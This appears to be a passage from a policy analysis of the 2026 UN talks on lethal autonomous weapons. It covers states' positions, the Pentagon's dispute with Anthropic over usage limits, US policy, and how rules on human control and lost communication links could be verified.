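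Most parties wanted the UN talks on autonomous weapons to move to negotiations. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). An Irish-led group proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama joined Ireland in pressing for a one-year deadline, but a proposal to finish by 2028 had wider support. Jurist cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

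Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding instrument. Under the convention's consensus rule, any one of them could block the timetable even if the other 127 parties supported it.

The fullest account of the last night of the talks is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as a possible replacement for "protocol". On Friday supporters of a treaty proposed a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text called only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions",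 and by 3:30 both had been removed.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed part of this. He told the news agency AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", but he didn't name them (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

Under its final mandate, the expert group is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. Thöni expects the work to separate weapons that the law of war already forbids from those that states could regulate. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. A text is therefore due by 2028, but it need not be a treaty, and any party can veto its wording or legal force.

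Because decisions required consensus, the majority kept making concessions to Russia. Each one weakened the text without winning Russia's agreement, until the text contained nothing that Russia had refused. The convention has produced no new restriction on a weapon since the mid-1990s, and its one later protocol, from 2003, deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions.

States could negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and Løvold thinks supporters now have to. A treaty among willing states could be much stricter, but the militaries most likely to jam each other's drones would probably not join. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks, since the convention brings together states with very different security interests.

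### Where the main military powers stand

Several governments explained their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript with some errors. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. He called human control important but wanted each state to choose the "forms and methods" of that control. Under that approach, a state could describe a search area fixed before launch as human control, and nobody would have grounds to object.

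The US delegate praised the experts' report and asked for a multi-year mandate, more sessions, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. He also suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law of war to these weapons. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Asking for more time is reasonable on such a technical subject, but it also delays any limit on weapons that armies are already buying.

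Israel's part in the November talks is known mainly from press reports that it resisted the timetable. Its earlier objections to the experts' wording, described above, suggest that it worried most about having to make a new legal determination each time it used a weapon.

China told the September meeting that it supports the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. This position does not commit it to a treaty or a date. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features of them: they are lethal, no person intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, their effects are indiscriminate, and they can learn in ways that exceed what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, as China seems to have meant, a jammed drone that destroys itself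 after an hour would fall outside the ban, as would almost any weapon now in use.

Ukrainian President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the world needs rules on AI in weapons now, and that this is as important as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. His government was also funding drones that keep attacking when jammed, and it later tested some that choose their own targets. These positions are consistent, since a country can want limits for everyone but refuse to accept them alone. But Ukraine would probably reject any rule that Russia could break without being detected.

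### What the experts' text covers when contact is lost

The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists measures that states "should" take to ensure this, such as limits on the types of target and the number of engagements, but contains nothing specific on lost contact.

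Under the measure closest to a rule for jamming, states should make sure people can deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" build in a way for the weapons to destroy or disable themselves. The "or" leaves the same gap as the Red Cross proposal, because a munition that nobody can contact may keep attacking as long as it eventually destroys or disables itself.

The September text seems weaker in places. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama's delegate regretted the absence of practical guidance on how people should apply judgment and control. France's delegate listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters among the subjects missing from the final report. The December draft had such a limit, which would have ruled out the unapproved pursuit of a tank column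 described earlier.

The text requires control and human judgment, which Italy's delegate said people can exercise "directly or indirectly". Before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated for the record that it reads the text as creating no new legal standard, not requiring constant direct control, and allowing a weapon to act by itself within limits that a person has already authorised (United Nations transcript, 4 September). No other delegation responded before the chair suspended the meeting. A government that relies on human judgment before launch could sign this text without changing its practice.

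The definition is more useful. The chair recorded that it depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon's category depends partly on what its users intend. A drone might wait for approval while its link works but be able to choose targets when the link fails. On the chair's reading, that drone is an autonomous weapon from the time it is built, whatever its owner's standing orders are. In August the ICRC, which had seen the July version of the definition, urged delegates not to weaken it.

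### The Pentagon and its suppliers

In the United States, part of the argument has been about contracts. The AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. A supplier that accepted this language could no longer set limits beyond those in the law.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused to give up two such limits, which barred the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for defence. He also worried that AI can assemble scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the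 law hasn't caught up.

Defence officials replied that they had no plans to do either, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations it would support. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

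Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that the company was likely to show that officials had punished it for its public criticism. But in April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final or addressed whether a weapon needs a human supervisor.

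Each side had a good point. Voters can't remove a company's managers, and generals would struggle to plan around terms that a supplier might reinterpret during a war. But "any lawful use" is a loose limit on autonomous weapons, because no US statute requires a person to supervise them. The dispute had little direct effect on jammed weapons, because the largest models run on servers that a drone can't reach without a link.

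### The June memorandum and the missing directive

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, turned the argument about contracts into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they may grant waivers of up to a year.

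The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as an order to drop suppliers that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026)). That is probably the intention, though the memorandum refers to the ability to disable or change a system and doesn't mention usage terms. A supplier that can't disable or change its software also can't act as an outside check on how the military uses it.

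The order's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September, and no revised version appears to be public. The memorandum also calls for yearly reviews of the directive. The department took about ten years to replace the 2012 version, so with yearly reviews, allies and weapon designers would have to get used to rules that can change much more often.

Two of the memorandum's requirements conflict when a weapon loses its communications link. AI systems must be "controllable", meaning that people can watch what a system does and correct it when necessary. Nobody can do that for a munition that has lost contact. But if a weapon must stop when its link fails, an adversary can disable it with a jammer, and the memorandum also requires agencies to prevent adversaries from disabling their systems. The drafters were probably thinking of software suppliers and hackers. Whoever revises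 the directive will still have to decide which requirement takes priority, and a commander planning a mission under jamming needs to know which one does.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could settle that question by statute. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee's text for the 2027 defence bill covered human supervision, a means to intervene, fail-safes, monitoring data and records. Supervision and intervention depend on a communications link. Only a fail-safe can restrain a jammed weapon in flight, so how the law defines "fail-safe" would matter most. A fail-safe that triggers when contact is lost would make a drone hold fire, while one that triggers only when the drone leaves its permitted area would let it keep attacking inside that area.

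Section 226 of the negotiated version of the bill covers uncrewed surface vessels. Boats are a sensible place to start because many return with their records intact and have room for extra receivers. But rules for boats alone would leave out loitering munitions, which lose their communication links more often and usually destroy their own records.

Neither text binds the Pentagon until both chambers pass a bill and the president signs it. Until then, the main American rule on supervision remains the department's own directive.

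### A veto can disappear after the inspection

Older arms control agreements mostly limited things that inspectors could count. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side destroy missiles that would have taken years to replace. By contrast, the requirement that a human approve a drone's fire may be a single setting. Even if an inspector confirms that a drone won't fire without approval, its owner can load different software onto the whole fleet the next day.

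Sampling doesn't solve this. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and has secretly altered the software on 5% of them. Inspectors who examine 59 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered drone, because the chance of missing every one is roughly 0.95^59, or just under 5%. That would be a good result for missiles, but software can be changed after the inspectors leave, so they learn only what the drones were running on the day of the visit.

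Governments are also reluctant to show their code. Turkey's statement in Geneva included a reservation that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Secrecy can hide a breach, but it also has a legitimate purpose, since an enemy who knew how a weapon recognises tanks could build better decoys.

Designers could make the veto harder to remove by putting it in hardware. The firing circuit might need a fresh code from a sealed chip, and the chip would release the code only after receiving a supervisor's signed approval. To get around this, an owner would have to open and rewire each weapon, which would break the seals and could take weeks for a large fleet. The owner could also build a second batch without the chip and hide it from inspectors. Small drones come from ordinary workshops, so that batch would be much harder to find than a missile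 factory.

### What outsiders could check under four rules

The table compares a ban on targeting people, limits on area and duration, a requirement for a live link, and mandatory logs.

| Rule | Checks before use | Checks after an attack | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on targeting people | Warhead, sensors and, if the owner agrees, the list of target types | Who died, and the target list in any weapon recovered intact | Load a different target list |
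| Limits on area and duration | Battery, fuel and speed, which set an upper limit | Place and time of the strike, compared with limits the owner recorded earlier | Record very loose limits |
| Live link | Whether the weapon has a receiver, and what it does in a demonstration when someone cuts the link | Whether the wreckage has an antenna or a cable | Change the lost-link setting |
| Mandatory logs | Whether the weapon has a recorder | The log, if it survives and the owner hands it over | Lose or rewrite the log |

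A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be hard to check by inspecting their software. An inspector could search for the ability to recognise a human figure, but a weapon that must avoid civilians needs the same ability. The two kinds of weapon differ in what the software does after it recognises someone, and that difference may be one line of code. Patterns of use would be better evidence. If autonomous drones kept striking people on foot, far from any vehicle, their owner would struggle to call each case an error. Investigators would still have to show that no pilot had chosen the victims, because pilots in Ukraine use ordinary drones to hunt soldiers every day.

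Hardware sets some limits on area and duration that software can't extend. A munition that flies at 90 km/h for at most 90 minutes can't hit anything more than 135 km from its launch point. A tighter limit, such as one valley for ten minutes, exists only in the mission file, and no government will publish that file before an attack.

Before launch, a force could calculate a short digital fingerprint of the file containing the weapon's limits and give a third party the fingerprint but not the file. If investigators later obtained the file, they could recalculate the fingerprint, and any change to the limits would produce a different one. A dishonest force could deposit fingerprints for ten different files and later produce whichever file looked best, so it would have to link each fingerprint to one particular weapon when depositing it. This method would show what the limits were, but not whether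 they were tight enough.

The live-link rule is the most relevant to this dispute and the hardest to check. A missing antenna is strong evidence of a breach, as with the drones that Ukrainian investigators examined in Zaporizhzhia. But finding an antenna proves very little, because a drone whose supervisor watched and chose not to object leaves the same wreckage as one whose supervisor was cut off by jamming, asleep or never there. Radio monitors near the front wouldn't settle the question either, since a weapon can listen for a stop command without transmitting. Fibre-optic drones are the exception, because the cable left on the ground is physical evidence that a person could have controlled the drone until impact, although it doesn't show that anyone did.

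Logs could fill that gap if they survived. One-way weapons usually destroy whatever they recorded in flight, but half of a useful log can be written before launch and kept on the ground. That half would show the software version, the mission limits, the lost-link setting and the officer who approved them. If each entry also contained a digital fingerprint of the one before, the fingerprints would no longer match if someone later deleted or altered an entry.

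Somebody outside the unit must have the power to demand the log. A foreign inspector is unlikely to get that power in wartime, but a parliament, a military prosecutor or an ally that hosts the launching force might. The December draft from Geneva already has a clause on internal investigation of possible violations. Logs are therefore more useful for a state's checks on itself than for checks between states.

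### Do rules without inspection change anything?

Much of the law of war has no inspectors. Nobody visits a headquarters to check whether a commander weighed civilian harm before an attack, yet many armies train officers to weigh it and assign lawyers to advise them. A rule on lost links could work the same way. Contracts would require engineers to set new drones to hold fire by default when they lose contact. Crews would practise with that setting, and changing it would require a signed order.

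The record on other weapons gives this some support. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and lasers designed to blind soldiers have not become a normal weapon. This is weak evidence, because few armies seem to have wanted them much. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is better evidence, because many armies did want mines. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the main check on them is the reports they make to each other.

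Breaches also get harder to hide as a weapon becomes common. Suppose each attack by an unlawful drone has a 1% chance of leaving wreckage that exposes the breach. The chance of at least one exposure is 63% after 100 attacks and 95% after 300. Programmers and soldiers may also reveal the breach. A state that used thousands of such drones could expect the world to find out, though only after many people had died.

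Sceptics answer that exposure doesn't deter a government that is willing to put up with it. Russian attacks on Ukrainian civilians have continued through years of publicity. In a democracy, courts, journalists and legislators may hold the military to a rule that its enemy ignores, so the rule binds only the side that was already more careful. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the mine treaty, which Russia had never joined. They had kept to the treaty until they thought that doing so might make them lose a war.

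Jamming strengthens the sceptics' case more for some rules than for others. A live-link requirement weakens a force most when an enemy is jamming it, which is also when a state gains most by cheating, and a breach leaves little physical evidence. A ban on targeting people weakens a force much less, because most targets beyond the reach of a cable are equipment, so a state gains less by cheating and loses less if its enemy cheats. Limits on area and duration fall in between, and their effect depends on how tight they are.

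The ease of changing software also protects the side that complies. A force that kept a tested but locked fallback mode could switch it on within hours of finding that its enemy had broken the rule. It would lose some battles in the meantime, but it wouldn't be helpless for the years it takes to build a new missile. But every party would then own weapons ready to fight without supervision, and a nervous commander might unlock them because of a rumour.

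Governments can begin with the part they can check, without waiting for a treaty. At the September meeting, the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to autonomous weapons, and India wanted a forum for comparing national practice. Governments could use such an exchange to show each other what a weapon does when its communications link is cut, and who is allowed to change that setting. A demonstration would put a stated default on record, though it wouldn't prove how the weapon is set in wartime. If investigators later recovered a drone with a different setting, its government would have to explain who had changed it.
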